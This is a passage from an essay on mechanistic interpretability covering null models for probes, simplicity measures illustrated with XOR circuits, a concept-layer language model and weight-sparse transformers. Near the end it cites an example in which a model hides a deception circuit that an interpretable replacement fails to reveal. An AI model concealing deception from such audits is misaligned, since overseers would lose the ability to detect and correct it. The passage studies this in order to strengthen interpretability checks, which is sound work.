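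The third experiment tested how well probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better. Both versions start with the same word vectors, so this null model isolates what the later layers contribute.

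Researchers can build other null models by reinitialising a single block, rotating a layer's activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained checkpoint. Several of these require no more than one run of the model. They test different things. For instance, shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels, and reinitialising a block tests whether the result depends on that block.

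However, a null model can't settle a tie between explanations. Suppose circuits A and B both reproduce Copies perfectly, while the best circuits in random networks are right only half the time. Both A and B pass, but we still don't know whether A, B or both are right. The comparison rules out the possibility that an explanation would have fitted any network equally well, but it doesn't compare rival explanations of the trained network. Using more random networks would make the p-value more precise without changing this.

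### When simplicity is a good tie-breaker

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. This can fail because two candidates are equally simple, as A and B are in Copies, or because the ranking depends on how we measure simplicity.

The two XOR recipes show how. Recipe 1, (a or b) and not (a and b), uses four logic gates, while Recipe 2, (a and not b) or (b and not a), uses five. But we can also build them from ReLU units, and read the output as 1 if the total is positive:

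- Recipe 1: relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1)
- Recipe 2: relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Each version has two units and six non-zero weights, but Recipe 1 also needs the offset −1, so Recipe 2 is simpler if we count the numbers a network has to store. Recipe 1 is simpler if we count gates, unless we treat "and not" as a single gate, in which case both recipes have three.

More data can't correct a bad choice of measure. Suppose we prefer fewer gates, so we initially think Recipe 1 is 70% likely and Recipe 2 is 30% likely. Both recipes predict every output equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at the 7 to 3 set by our preference, however many outputs we observe.

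We can justify a measure of simplicity if we have reason to think it matches how the network came about. For example, when training penalises large weights, we have some reason to prefer explanations with small weights, and we can test that preference on networks whose mechanism we know. We also have a practical reason to prefer short explanations when we want to understand something, since people can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once, but this is not evidence that the network works as the short explanation describes.

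### Building the explanation into the model

Developers can restrict a model so that fewer explanations fit it, instead of choosing among them after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model of this kind from the company Guide Labs. It has about 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens.

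The developers inserted a layer of named concepts between the main network and the final step that scores possible words. Their software had first extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model also has a channel for whatever the concepts miss.

The layer's contributions add up exactly to each word's score. For instance, a score of 5 for "Paris" might be the sum of 3 from a "France" concept, 1 from a "travel" concept and 1 from the remainder. Suppressing "France" would then lower the score by 3. Unlike SAE features, these concept values are part of the model's own computation.

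Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. They also trained smaller models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of compute, and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This last comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the other models also had more training. All these figures come from the developer.

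Fixing the last step doesn't determine the earlier ones. Suppose the "France" concept should be active when exactly one of two clues is present. The main network could compute this with either XOR recipe, and the concept layer would receive the same value. The list of contributions would be correct and identical in both cases, so we couldn't tell from it which recipe the network used.

A concept's value may also contain more than its name suggests. If the model used slightly different values of "France" to record whether a text was formal, the contributions to each word would still add up exactly, but the label would be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem in Concept Embedding Models, an earlier design that regains accuracy by letting uninterpretable information leak into the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues report that, with more compute, their models predicted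 the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These changes make the interface more informative, but they don't show how the network computes the concepts.

Another approach is to train a language model together with an SAE, so that the model's activations really are sums of a few dictionary directions. According to Barez and colleagues, recent work also keeps the directions nearly perpendicular, which makes the code for each activation unique. This addresses the ambiguity of ordinary SAEs more directly than improving reconstruction does, though two networks could still compute the same code in different ways.

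### Models with very few weights

Weight-sparse transformers restrict the whole network instead of one layer. After each step, training keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. As Barez and colleagues explain, the resulting circuits for particular tasks are much smaller, and ablations show that they are necessary and sufficient. Greater sparsity makes the model worse at its tasks. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but training them takes much more compute than usual, and researchers have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

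In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights in these models have a role people can understand. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark".

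To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.010 and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of only 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if its best rule recovered at least 75% of the effect and the opposite rule at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would recover everything.

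The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The strict test used ten more pieces of text and required a reliably high average score.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
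| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity raised the strict rate about sixfold. Most of the non-zero weights still failed. The abstract's range of 12–31% is higher than the strict rates for both sparse models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that a rule describes when a weight matters, which is only part of understanding it. For example, a weight that matters after a quotation mark might make the word "called" more or less likely. The test also scores a weight by its best rule without requiring other rules to fail. If every quotation mark in the text opens a line of speech, "after a quotation mark" and "at the start of speech" would score the same.

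Sparsity doesn't determine the algorithm in advance either, since both XOR algorithms need six non-zero weights. But it leaves fewer spare components that could support a rival explanation, much as training on several logic gates did in Méloux and colleagues' small networks. Having so few connections also gives a researcher a better chance of checking the remaining candidates.

### Open challenges or fundamental barriers

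Barez and colleagues call three limits of mechanistic interpretability "open challenges but not fundamental barriers": explanations are often incomplete, the methods scale poorly to large models, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. Better units of analysis and searches that need less compute could plausibly help with all three.

That list does not include ties between explanations. Elsewhere, Barez and colleagues call identifiability "a stubborn issue" for SAEs and recommend treating SAE features as one workable approximation rather than the true features. They also leave open whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description.

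Barez and colleagues give an example of why this matters for safety. Suppose researchers replace part of a model with a more readable copy and find no circuit for deception in the copy. The original may still contain one, because the two can produce the same outputs in different ways. Barez and colleagues suggest testing the copy against the original with interchanges, or proving a limit on how far their internal computations can differ when the reconstruction is good. Matching outputs alone can't provide such a limit, so any proof would also have to use evidence about the internal values or restrict the computations allowed.

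Their optimism is reasonable when further interventions can distinguish between the explanations, as in Copies. But if two explanations give the same answer to every query we care about, better methods can't separate them on those queries. We would then have to ask a new question, justify restricting the candidates, or report both explanations.
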